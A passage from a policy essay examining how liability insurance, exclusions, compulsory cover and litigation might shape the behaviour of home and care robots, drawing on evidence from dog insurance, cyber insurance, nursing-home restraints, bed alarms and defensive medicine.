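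Insurers can also exclude a single dog. Claims Journal's *Industry Developing Dog Exclusions for Homeowners Policies* describes a standard form that the owner has to sign. The form's instructions advise insurers to record the dog's distinguishing features, because an owner could rename the dog. A robot exclusion would need similar care, since a maker could rename a software version or a skill. Other insurers consider the individual dog's behaviour, which is closer to the graded lifting clause. State Farm considers a dog's bite history, and United Policyholders' *The Ultimate Guide to Home Insurance for Dog Owners* reports that Liberty Mutual considers training, temperament, past losses and vaccinations.

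Insurers often ask pool owners for a locked fence and may object to a diving board. Fences reduce child drownings, but many local laws require them anyway, so it is hard to know how many families built one because of their insurer. Trampoline exclusions are even weaker evidence that insurers change behaviour, because a family can keep the trampoline and go without cover, and there are no good public figures on how many do.

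Burglar alarms are a useful precedent for human confirmation, because an alarm does little good if nobody responds. AXA's *Business Choice policy wording*, for small businesses, defines a key holder as someone available at all times to accept alarm signals and let people into the premises. A robot policy could likewise require a named person to answer the robot's requests. It could also specify what the robot does if nobody answers within 30 seconds.

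Water-leak sensors are the closest comparison to a robot's built-in force limit. A sensor that only sounds an alarm depends on someone being at home, but one that also closes the water valve works while the family is away. Insurers may offer a discount for fitting a sensor or require one after a leak. The benefit is hard to measure because a household that has just had a flood would probably have fewer claims the next year even without a sensor. A fair test would compare similar homes with and without sensors over the same months.

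### Legal limits on policy terms

American states generally require insurance rates to be adequate and not excessive or unfairly discriminatory, so an insurer that wanted to charge more for robots that lift people might have to justify the difference to a regulator. Regulators can also control wording. In 2002 Connecticut issued guidelines on mould exclusions and told insurers to withdraw and refile any that did not conform, according to Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Issues Mold Guidelines for Insurers* (2002). The state exempts many commercial policies from review, so a crude clause about lifting people might get less scrutiny in a robot maker's policy than in a household's. But Insurance Journal's *Claims Made Commercial Lines Filings Now Subject to Scrutiny in Connecticut* (2024) reports that the state withdrew an exemption for claims-made policies after a sample of filings revealed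 compliance problems.

Dog laws show how legislators might deal with blanket exclusions for robots. Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Homeowners' liability insurance; dogs* (2022) summarises an earlier New York rule that stopped insurers from refusing, cancelling or charging more for a policy solely because of a dog's breed. The rule did not mention exclusions, so an insurer could arguably have sold a policy that excluded the dog. The current text, in Justia's *Homeowners' Liability Insurance; Dogs* (2025), also bars insurers from excluding or reducing cover by breed. According to FindLaw's *Homeowners' liability insurance; dogs*, insurers may still refuse cover or charge more if the authorities have designated the individual dog as dangerous. A similar robot law could forbid blanket exclusions for lifting but let insurers act on evidence about a particular model.

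Other states have protected the people who get hurt. *Dog Breed Restrictions in Homeowners Insurance* (Kaminski, 2005) describes a Pennsylvania law that requires owners of dangerous dogs to have at least $50,000 of liability insurance or an equivalent bond, and bars that insurance from excluding any breed. Virginia allowed insurers to exclude a dangerous animal, but only with the policyholder's written and witnessed consent. This requirement ensures that owners know about the exclusion, but it doesn't protect the people their dogs bite.

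In Britain, section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015* stops an insurer from using a breach of a term to refuse a claim if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. The rule covers terms that would tend to reduce a particular kind of loss if followed. The government's notes on the Act give the example of a flooded house whose owner had fitted the wrong window lock. The insurer should pay, because the lock could not have affected the flood.

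The test for refusing a claim is whether the breach of a condition could have increased the risk of the injury, not whether it caused the injury. Suppose a resident's mobility assessment is a week overdue and the robot's battery burns her while charging. The insurer would have to pay, because the missed assessment had no bearing on the fire. If the robot instead broke her arm while helping her up, the insurer might be able to refuse under a clause that allowed this, even if a new assessment would have given the same result.

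Section 11 does not apply to terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on commercial use. An insurer might therefore describe its product as cover for "a robot used for cleaning and laundry" and argue that lifting is not covered. Gurses (2018) regards deciding whether a term defines the risk as a whole as central to applying the section.

The Act also softens warranties, which are promises that the policyholder must keep exactly. Get Indemnity's *The Insurance Act 2015* explains that a breach now suspends cover instead of ending it permanently. If an owner had warranted that the robot would run current software but installed an update late, on Tuesday, the delay would not defeat a claim for soup the robot spilled on Wednesday.

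An insurer can't contract out of these rules to a consumer's disadvantage, though it can agree harsher terms with a business if it makes them clear. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 also protects consumers against unfair terms, but courts do not assess the fairness of a term that defines the main subject of the contract if it is prominent and in plain language. An exclusion for lifting would probably survive if it were stated clearly on the first page, but might not if it were hidden on page 40. Some American states have rules like section 11. Nebraska, for example, requires a breach to have contributed to the loss.

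### One maker or ten thousand households

A condition in 10,000 household policies affects a robot only if the family reads it, remembers it and is able to follow it. If 40% of families do, it affects 4,000 robots. If the same condition is in the maker's policy, the maker can apply it to the whole fleet with one software update. Dog insurers have no equivalent, because nobody can change the behaviour of all insured dogs at once.

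That is another reason to put force limits and fallbacks in the maker's policy, but it also makes a badly chosen term more harmful. If an insurer writes the crude lifting clause into a maker's policy, the maker may remove lifting from all its robots, including those in homes where it was preventing falls. If the clause were in a family's own policy, the family could ignore it and still ask the robot for help.

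The maker doesn't have to give every robot the same behaviour, though. An update could contain the graded rules, and each care home could enter its residents' assessments. With the same software, the robot would then help one resident to stand and call a carer for another.

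## Judging whether insurance reduces harm

One clause in a robot maker's insurance policy can change how its whole fleet behaves, so it matters whether insurers write good clauses. Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers have the knowledge and the motive to do so. Some see insurers as private safety regulators that often do better than governments. Others think insurance mostly makes people less careful, and insurers at best offset part of that effect.

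### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) made the best-known argument that insurers can reduce harm in *Outsourcing Regulation*, and the Cato Institute, an American think tank, published a shorter version. Ben-Shahar and Logue first argue that insurers have better information than regulators or courts. A government inspector sees a small sample of what companies do, and a court hears only the cases that someone brings, while insurers see their customers' claims year after year and pool this information through shared rating bureaus. They also argue that insurers, unlike safety agencies, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

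Insurers also profit from preventing losses. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps whatever it doesn't pay out in claims. Before the sale, requiring a cheap precaution can help it win business by letting it charge less. Suppose a $20 wrist sensor lowers a robot's expected claims by $50 a year. An insurer that requires the sensor can cut the premium by $40, which leaves the customer $20 better off in the first year and the insurer $10 better off.

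Insurance prices also give customers a choice. A regulator usually has to either require a precaution or not, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for it. Customers who can take the precaution cheaply will do so, and the others can pay the higher premium.

Ben-Shahar and Logue think a maker's liability insurer is much better placed to improve products than the injured person's health insurer. A health insurer rarely knows which products its customers own, and it often covers a whole workforce at one price. A product liability insurer examines one manufacturer at a time and asks about its designs, inspections and suppliers. A robot maker's insurer might therefore ask how hard the robot grips, which a resident's health insurer is unlikely to do.

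Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, sort insurers' tools into seven groups. Insurers set prices by risk, choose whom to cover, write contract terms, manage claims, offer services that prevent losses, pay for research and education, and deal with public regulators. Almost all insurers use the first four to some degree. Loss-prevention services are less common, and only some insurers fund research or lobby for safety laws. These rarer activities are the most likely to teach a robot maker something new. Finding out how firmly a robot should hold an 85-year-old, for example, requires laboratory work that an underwriter doesn't need to do to exclude lifting from a policy.

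### The case against

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are prominent critics of this view. They argue, according to Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance*, that insurance encourages risk-taking by paying for losses, and that insurers often fail to offset this effect.

An insurer can't keep the benefits of its own safety research. Suppose it spends $250,000 on tests and discovers that a robot should pause for two seconds before helping someone up. The pause lowers expected claims from $30 to $20 per robot-year, which saves $100,000 a year in a fleet of 10,000, so the insurer needs two and a half years to recover its money. But once the maker has added the pause, it can switch to a rival insurer that can charge less because it has no research to pay for, or it might decide it no longer needs insurance.

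Insurers can also reduce what they pay without preventing any injuries. Avraham and Porat call this loss-shifting, and their examples include refusing claims without justification and giving advice on how to avoid lawsuits. After the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in harassment cases, insurers generally told employers how to make claims easier to defend and said less about preventing harassment. A robot maker's insurer could similarly recommend that the robot refuse to help people up, which would lower the maker's liability but not the number of falls.

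Avraham and Porat's most controversial claim is that, in the long run, insurers as a group need people to face risks. A single insurer gains from fewer accidents this year, but people would buy little insurance if accidents were rare. Avraham and Porat cite commentators who believe that motor insurers tried to slow down self-driving cars, which could shrink the industry's largest line of business by an estimated 60% by 2050. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that motor insurers lobbied to make airbags mandatory, and that other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately raise risks. The suspicion is weaker for home robots, because they bring insurers new business and don't yet threaten an existing line.

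The evidence on whether insurance reduces harm is mixed. Trout reviews studies in which insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased routine pollution. A study of traffic deaths found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful.

### What cyber insurers tried

Cyber insurance offers a recent test of whether insurers can make a fast-changing technology safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers mostly failed to do so, and that the same problems will affect insurance for many kinds of AI.

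Cyber insurers started with little data. American states required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret, so the early policies mainly covered breaches. Later policies also covered ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers did not foresee the surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

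Insurers used long questionnaires to judge how secure a customer was. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, even if it had left it off for its most important accounts. Customers and brokers resisted closer inspection, and an insurer that insisted on it could lose business to a less demanding rival. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security saved little on insurance.

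Insurers also learned less than they could have from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the record might help someone sue.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, partly with help from cloud companies, and agree on several requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts give evidence of what companies installed, but neither estimates how many attacks multi-factor authentication stopped. Many companies would probably have adopted it anyway as attacks became more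 common.

Robot accidents should be easier for insurers to learn about than cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to model accidents with visible physical consequences, such as crashes of self-driving cars, if there are enough of them. A broken arm caused by a robot is also visible, and in an accident there is no hacker changing tactics to get around the safeguards. But a fall after a robot has refused to help is more like an unreported cyberattack, because nobody has to tell the insurer about it.

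Here too, a maker's lawyers may prefer that its engineers not write down why a robot gripped too hard. European courts can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence, which discourages hiding it, but they can't order a maker to hand over an analysis that nobody carried out.

### When insurance lowers harm and when it raises it

Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI, offers a framework for telling the good cases from the bad. In simplified form, it is a sum:

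harm with insurance = harm without insurance + harm from weaker care − harm the insurer prevents

Suppose a maker's uninsured robots cause $1 million of injuries a year. Once insured, the maker tests them less, which adds $150,000. If the insurer's inspections and prices prevent $250,000 of injuries, the total falls to $900,000. If they prevent only $50,000, the total rises to $1.1 million.

An insurer can't improve a company's level of care if the company already takes the right amount. Trout therefore looks first for reasons a company would take too little or too much care without insurance, then asks whether insurers are able and willing to correct the problem. He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that injure outsiders and cost more than $100 million. He finds much less in small accidents that harm customers, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous.

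Most robot accidents would be small, and many would hurt the buyer or the buyer's family. A care home resident is harder to classify, because she uses the robot but didn't choose it, and she may be too frail to move to another home to avoid it. Catastrophes could become possible as fleets grow. The faulty update in the earlier example injured 100 people in a fleet of 10,000 robots. The same fault in a fleet of a million would injure 10,000 people and cost $300 million.

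### Makers that cannot pay

A company is "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay the damages it might owe. Suppose a start-up has assets of $2 million, and there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update will cause $50 million of injuries. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose at most $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It has little reason to spend $100,000 on tests that would remove the danger.

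An insurer that covered the full $50 million would charge at least $500,000 a year. If it dropped that charge once the start-up had run the tests, the start-up would save five times what the tests cost. But the start-up would not choose to buy this insurance, because it would pay $500,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

Fear of bankruptcy can also make a company too careful. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose their future profits as well as their current assets if the company fails. The company may take more care than is worthwhile when lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but it takes too little when the main threat is weak sales. A small maker with healthy sales might therefore stop its robots from helping people to stand because a single verdict could ruin it. Insurance would make this maker less cautious, which could make its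 customers safer.

Care homes can also be judgment-proof, for example when one company runs the home and another owns the building. Most households could not pay for a serious injury out of savings. Their home insurance often covers it, which helps the injured person. But the premium hardly depends on how the household uses the robot, so the insurance does little to make them careful.

### Competition and shared research

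Competition tends to make products safer when buyers can judge safety, and less safe when they can't. A family can compare robots' prices and watch videos of them folding shirts, but it can't see how gently each one catches a falling person. An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to test the robot honestly, so its certificate would be more informative to buyers than the maker's advertising.

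Care homes, unlike households, compete for residents, and the US government publishes the share of each nursing home's long-stay residents who have had a fall with a major injury. This figure includes falls after a robot refused to help, so it rewards useful help in a way that a maker's claims record doesn't, though it relies on the homes' own reports.

Competition also discourages makers from doing research that their rivals can copy. If one maker pays to find out how firmly a robot can safely hold a frail arm, the others can use the answer for free, so each has a reason to wait. Care homes have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the first home to try a new robot skill shows the others which residents it suits.

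Insurers could share the cost of such research. American motor insurers fund the IIHS's crash tests, and a similar laboratory could test robots' grips and catches on instrumented dummies. Trout warns that insurers rarely cooperate like this, and the law may discourage them further. If research proved that holding a resident by a waist belt was safer than holding an arm, lawyers could use it to argue that every robot that grips arms was defectively designed. An insurer that covered most of those robots would have to pay for lawsuits that its own research had made easier to win.

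Trout makes a similar point, that under negligence law a dominant insurer may prefer to keep the industry's standards low. Strict liability weakens this motive, because the company pays for the injury regardless of what other companies normally do. The European Directive is closer to strict liability than the American rules on design defects are.

### Which insurers try hardest

An insurer with few rivals keeps more of the savings from its safety work. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover for US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what it finds.

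Mutual insurers, which belong to their customers, have another advantage, because the savings go back to the people who paid for the prevention. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, accepts only plant owners that belong to the industry's own inspection body, and uses that body's findings to set premiums. Trout reports that most of the best examples of insurers improving safety involve mutuals. He also concedes to the sceptics that American Nuclear Insurers already covered reactor operators at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The industry created its mutual and its inspection body only afterwards.

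Robot insurance has neither a dominant insurer nor a well-known mutual. Several companies are competing for early customers, and Trout notes that insurers entering a new market may charge too little to win business and collect data. Robot makers could form a mutual, but they would have to share accident records with direct competitors, many of them in China. Care homes would find it easier to form one, as some American homes already buy liability cover from customer-owned insurers.

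Insurers inspect and advise large companies much more than small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insuring a maker with 100,000 robots could justify months of testing, while a care home might get a yearly visit and a household a questionnaire.

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm even when insurers can't measure each customer's precautions. If premiums rise with a company's size, they make expansion more expensive and slow the growth of a reckless industry. This argument fits AI developers racing to release more powerful models, but it is less convincing for care robots, because a charge on every hour of use also discourages use that prevents falls.

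### Making insurance compulsory

Compulsory insurance forces judgment-proof start-ups to buy cover and stops customers from dropping it once an insurer has helped them become safer. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually did the same.

Some states have higher minimums for self-driving cars. California requires companies testing them to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. Florida requires at least $1 million of cover for fully autonomous cars in ride-hailing networks.

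Since November 2023, South Korea has had a rule specifically for robots. It allows certified outdoor robots, such as delivery machines, to use pavements and requires the companies that run them to have liability cover. Neither the American rules nor the Korean one applies to robots that stay indoors.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to compensate people when no insurance applied. In 2020 it proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems should be strictly liable and carry insurance, with damages for death or injury capped at €2 million. An operator could be the person who used the system or the company that kept it running, so both a household and a robot's maker might have needed cover. The Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

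The effect of a law like this depends on how much insurance it requires. If the start-up with a $50 million risk had to insure only the first $5 million, its premium would reflect about $50,000 of the $500,000 in expected harm. Trout would prefer a narrow requirement with high limits, aimed at catastrophes rather than routine accidents. He would also bar companies from meeting it through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer has little independence. For robots, the law could require makers to insure against a fault that affects the whole fleet, and leave minor accidents to ordinary policies.

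Compulsory insurance covers only what the law makes people pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft California policy report, argues that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. If a maker owes nothing when its robot refuses to help, it would pay no premium for those refusals, even if the law required it to buy $50 million of cover.

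### When insurers withdraw

A compulsory insurance law also gives insurers a veto, because a robot that nobody will insure can't legally operate. Insurers may have nearly as much power without such a law. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in American business, and that it is "regulating by withdrawal". Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI altogether, when they could instead cover companies that follow good safety practices.

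CSIS compares this with the 2012 sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most large ports would not let uninsured tankers dock, so Iran's exports fell sharply. CSIS counts more than 60 American insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites the 80% approval rate, which covered only three insurers' requests.

Insurers have good reason to exclude risks while they can't estimate their losses. An insurer that guesses too low could run out of money, leaving all its customers without cover, including those who don't own a robot. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Exclusions can also be the first stage of a new market. Cyber insurers began with narrow policies and widened them as they gained experience. CSIS agrees that insurers are responding rationally to the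 evidence they have. It reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests in a standard framework for insurability: insurers can't estimate the largest possible loss, they can't estimate how often losses will happen, and they can't see how customers use the technology.

These objections apply to some robot accidents more than others. A robot that knocks over one visitor causes much the same injury as a large dog would, and insurers know what that costs. The largest possible loss is hard to estimate mainly when a fault affects a whole fleet. An insurer could therefore cover individual accidents in full but set a low limit on cover for shared faults. This would protect its finances and still let it collect claims data.

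A general exclusion would also affect care homes and families differently. A care home would probably stop using the robot because its managers, lenders and lawyers would notice the gap in cover. A family might never read the exclusion and so keep using its robot, for example to carry soup past guests, with no insurance to pay for burns. Withdrawing cover would then remove robots from places with trained staff to supervise them while leaving them in homes without such staff.

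### Which conditions hold for robots

Robot makers best meet the conditions for insurance to reduce harm. Some are young companies that couldn't pay for a serious fault, and their customers can't judge how safe a robot's grip is. An insurer can examine the software of a whole fleet at once, and injuries from contact leave evidence. If makers had to carry insurance with high limits, it would probably reduce the number of people their robots hurt directly. The case is weaker for care homes, because they don't control the software, though insurers can visit them, and it is weakest for households.

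Other conditions don't hold yet but could. Insurers have few claims to learn from, and no mutual or dominant insurer has a strong reason to pay for research. Larger fleets and shared records would help with both problems.

The mismatch between liability and harm will persist as the market grows. In the earlier comparison of designs, helping with a firm grip caused $80,000 of grip injuries but prevented falls costing $1.5 million. If the insurer persuaded the maker to switch that help off, it would save up to $80,000 in claims and pay for almost none of the extra falls, and it could record the change as successful loss prevention.

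## How liability has affected caution in human care

Nursing homes and hospitals have struggled for decades to tell whether fewer claims mean fewer injuries. Researchers there have sometimes counted the injuries that caution causes as well as those it prevents. Their studies don't separate the effects of lawsuits, insurance and government rules, which don't always affect behaviour in the same direction.

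### Restraints and bed alarms

American nursing homes used to tie many residents into beds and chairs. *The Effect of a Restraint Reduction Program on Physical Restraint Rates* reports that 28–37% of residents were restrained before stricter regulation, and about 5% by 2007. Staff believed restraints prevented falls, and that a home could lose a lawsuit if an unrestrained resident fell. In 1990, the nursing researchers Lois Evans and Neville Strumpf listed both beliefs among their "myths" about restraint.

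The belief that restraints prevent falls has not held up well. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* reports that 80% of restrained residents in Dutch homes were restrained to prevent falls and resulting injuries. It cites a 1996 study by Capezuti and colleagues that found no lower risk of falls or injuries among restrained residents. Staff may have restrained the people most likely to fall, which could hide a benefit, so evidence from homes that reduced restraint is more useful. In the 1990s, Neufeld and colleagues followed 16 American homes with 2,075 beds as they cut restraint use from 41% to 4%. Falls and minor injuries became more common, but the rate of moderate and serious injuries fell from 7.5% to 4.4%. The study had no comparison homes, but the result is plausible because restraint weakens muscles and a resident who climbs over a bed rail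 falls further than one who gets up without a rail in the way.

Regulation probably caused most of the decline in restraint use. The Nursing Home Reform Act of 1987 gave American residents the right to be free from restraints used for discipline or convenience, and *Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* concludes that it helped. That review found rates ranging from 1.9% in the United States to 84.5% in Spain, although some of the gap may come from whether researchers count bed rails. The Act changed the behaviour of American homes by limiting their use of restraints, even though they could still be sued over falls.

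Bed alarms came to do part of the same job. A pressure pad sounds an alarm when a patient starts to get up, so a nurse can come. In a trial published in 2012 that covered 27,672 patients, Ronald Shorr and colleagues randomly chose which of 16 nursing units in an American hospital would receive training and encouragement to use the alarms. Those units used alarms on about 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with fewer than two on the other units. The researchers found no significant difference in falls, injuries or the use of restraints.

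Later trials had similar results. Haines, Stephen and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls*, pooled 11 randomised trials and found 7% fewer falls with alarms, with a margin of error from 17% fewer to 4% more. Injuries from falls did not change. Studies without plans registered in advance reported more favourable results, apparently in part because some stopped collecting data after a few good months.

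In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) asked staff on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne to use fewer alarms or none. Hospital representatives had agreed beforehand to tolerate at most two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days. Wards that cut back stayed just within that limit. The result for wards that tried to stop completely was inconclusive, because the data could not rule out 3.7 extra falls. Patients on those wards said that alarms disturbed their sleep less. Pu and colleagues also cite earlier observations that 52% of alarms were false, and that a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive, which is longer than most people take to stand up and fall.

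None of these trials measured fear of lawsuits. But an alarm lets a hospital show that it took a precaution, which may help explain why alarms remain common. Payment rules also matter. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain injuries from falls in the hospital, and a later study co-written by Shorr found that nurses used bed alarms more often after the change.

### Lawsuits and nursing-home quality

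Good nursing homes are nearly as likely to be sued as bad ones, which suggests that lawsuits do little to make homes more careful. Studdert, Spittal and Mello (2011) linked claims against 1,465 American homes from 1998 to 2006 with inspection records and other measures of quality. Homes with the best inspection records had a 40% chance of being sued in a given year, compared with 47% for those with the worst. *McKnight's*, a trade publication, reports that 61% of the claims led to a payment, which averaged about $200,000. Falls were the most common subject, at 26.6% of claims.

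On these figures, a home that rose from the worst inspection record to the best might save about $8,500 a year before legal costs (7% of 61% of $200,000), which would not pay for one extra carer. An insured home could save even less, unless its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium.

Stevenson, Spittal and Studdert (2013) used 6,471 claims against 1,514 homes to study quality of care after litigation. Quality did not improve and may have declined slightly. A doubling of payments was associated with 1.1% more failures at inspection and a 2.2% higher rate of pressure ulcers. Most of the associations they tested were not statistically significant.

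The threat of a lawsuit might still improve care at homes that have not yet faced one. Konetzka, Park and colleagues (2013) tested this in 2,245 homes across six states, using the number of recent claims in each county to measure the threat. As claims rose, homes employed a slightly larger share of registered nurses, and pressure sores became slightly less common in well-staffed homes. Troyer and Thompson (2004), in *The Impact of Litigation on Nursing Home Quality*, found that quality fell at the home facing a claim but was higher across the homes of a chain facing one. This may be because head offices can change staffing and procedures at all their homes, while a single home has to find money and time for its defence.

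These studies cover lawsuits against a mostly insured industry, so they cannot show how liability would affect care without insurance. They do suggest that an insurer would learn little about a care home's quality from its claims record alone.

### Lifting by hand

Many employers try to prevent carers' back injuries with no-lifting policies, which replace most manual lifts with hoists and sliding sheets. Collins and colleagues (2004) studied one such programme for 1,728 nursing staff in six American nursing homes. Workers' compensation claims for injuries from handling residents fell by about 61%. Equipment and training cost $158,556, and savings in compensation covered this in less than three years. The study had no comparison homes, so other safety improvements in the same period could explain part of the drop in claims.

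In a Canadian randomised trial by Yassi and colleagues (2001), staff on hospital wards with a "no strenuous lifting" programme did less manual handling and felt less tired, but their injury rate did not fall significantly.

These policies save money for the employer and its compensation insurer, but a badly designed ban harms the person who needs lifting. The English High Court considered this conflict in a case about two sisters, aged 26 and 22, with profound physical and learning disabilities. They lived with their mother and stepfather, who wanted East Sussex County Council's carers to lift the sisters by hand for some tasks, while the council preferred to use equipment.

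In *A & Ors v East Sussex County Council & Anor*, the judge, Munby (2003), held that a blanket ban on manual lifting was "most unlikely to be lawful", even with exceptions for saving life or for lifts that no machine could do. British regulations tell employers to avoid hazardous lifting so far as is reasonably practicable, which he read as a duty to reduce risk rather than eliminate it. An employer has to weigh the likely injury to its carer against the effect on the disabled person, including her dignity and her chances to leave the house.

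In his examples, carers would probably break the law if they left one of the sisters sitting in the bath for long because the hoist had distressed her, or if they stopped taking the sisters swimming because the pool had no hoist. One of the sisters had already begun to slide out of a sling during a bath, and carers had to lift her out by hand.

The sisters did not win everything. Their lawyers argued that carers should lift by hand whenever the sisters resisted a hoist, unless the carer faced a very high risk of very serious injury. Munby rejected this because carers have rights too, and he expected hoists to be the better choice for most daily lifts at home. He also warned against assuming that lifting by hand is always more dignified, since some people would rather use a hoist than have a stranger hold them.

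The judgment is narrower than *Community Care*'s "Court rules council was wrong to impose total ban on manual lifting" suggested when it described the decision as a defeat for the council's ban. The council denied ever having had a blanket ban. It had revised its code in June 2002, and all sides accepted that the new code was lawful. Munby set out principles and left the council to finish its assessments of the two women.

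He drew partly on a 2002 appeal about an ambulanceman who injured his back carrying a patient downstairs. Lady Justice Hale compared the ambulance service with a furniture remover, which can refuse a job that endangers its staff. An ambulance service can't simply refuse, because it owes a duty to the patient, and a court has to judge its precautions in light of that duty. The comparison is useful for robots because it shows that how precautions are judged depends heavily on whether refusal is allowed.

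### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, introduced the term "dignity of risk" for this problem in 1972. After visiting services in Denmark and Sweden, he argued that there is dignity in taking ordinary risks, such as working with machinery, travelling alone and forming relationships, and that people protected from all such risks lose part of a normal life. The term later spread to the care of old people, where the risks are more often walking without a frame or bathing without a helper.

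Australia's strengthened aged-care standards, in force since November 2025, direct providers to support risk-taking that promotes a person's independence and quality of life. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, a British government guide on dementia from 2010, advises staff to consider an activity's benefits as well as its dangers and to record how they reached a decision. That record may also protect staff if the person is later hurt.

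Daily practice can be more cautious than the guidance. The title of one study of staff in long-term dementia care, *We usually choose safety over freedom*, quotes a participant. But the same staff preferred getting residents to move over sedating them, because sedated residents fell more. They also described using equipment in ways that helped residents, such as raising bed rails at night at a resident's request.

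The principle covers only risks that a person has chosen or would choose. For example, a resident who accepts that she may fall while a robot steadies her has not agreed to rely on a grip that was badly tested.

### How much lawsuits change medicine

Doctors can respond to the threat of lawsuits by ordering tests and treatments of little value, which economists call positive defensive medicine. They can also avoid risky procedures or patients, which is called negative defensive medicine. A robot that declines to help someone stand is closer to the negative kind, but researchers have measured the positive kind far more often.

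*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that had directly limited doctors' liability, for instance by capping damages, medical spending fell by 5–9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications. Spending fell more for the less severe form of the disease, where doctors probably had more choice of treatment. NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* reports that the extra treatment prompted by liability cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

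The American military offers a cleaner comparison, because active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment at military hospitals. Their relatives can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences and the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to hospitals where they could sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) adds that diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Military doctors are more likely to be on salary, and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

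The results for childbirth were the opposite. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) found that doctors in the same military hospitals performed more caesareans when patients could not sue. The same liability rule can evidently lead doctors to do more in one department and less in another.

Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, which was funded by a hospital association. Caps on damages for pain and suffering often reduced the use of services other than tests and obstetrics, generally without making patients worse off. For obstetric procedures, they counted ten reductions, ten increases and 30 results with no clear effect. They also found that caps increased the supply of doctors in some settings, which suggests that liability can keep doctors away.

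There is less evidence that liability makes care better. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of lawsuits and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link. An editorial published with the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that it combined subtle changes in state law, which doctors often misunderstand, with more direct measures such as claims. This could have hidden a real effect. The content of the law may matter more than its severity. Frakes and Jena (2016) found evidence that treatment improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards.

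Two newer studies come closer to measuring negative defensive medicine. In *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021) found that emergency doctors in Florida oversaw 9% fewer discharges after a malpractice accusation and spent 5% more on each. The effect was similar when the patient dropped the accusation, so it cannot be mainly a response to paying damages.

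In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, Fang, Li and Xiang (2025) followed doctors in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, the doctors turned away high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, and patients did no better. Doctors in departments that the lawsuit had not named reacted too. Doctors responded about as strongly when the hospital won as when it lost, and much more strongly when someone assaulted a colleague. Fang and colleagues conclude that fear rather than money drove the doctors' response. The reaction faded within ten weeks.

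### Anaesthesia, where claims led to better monitoring

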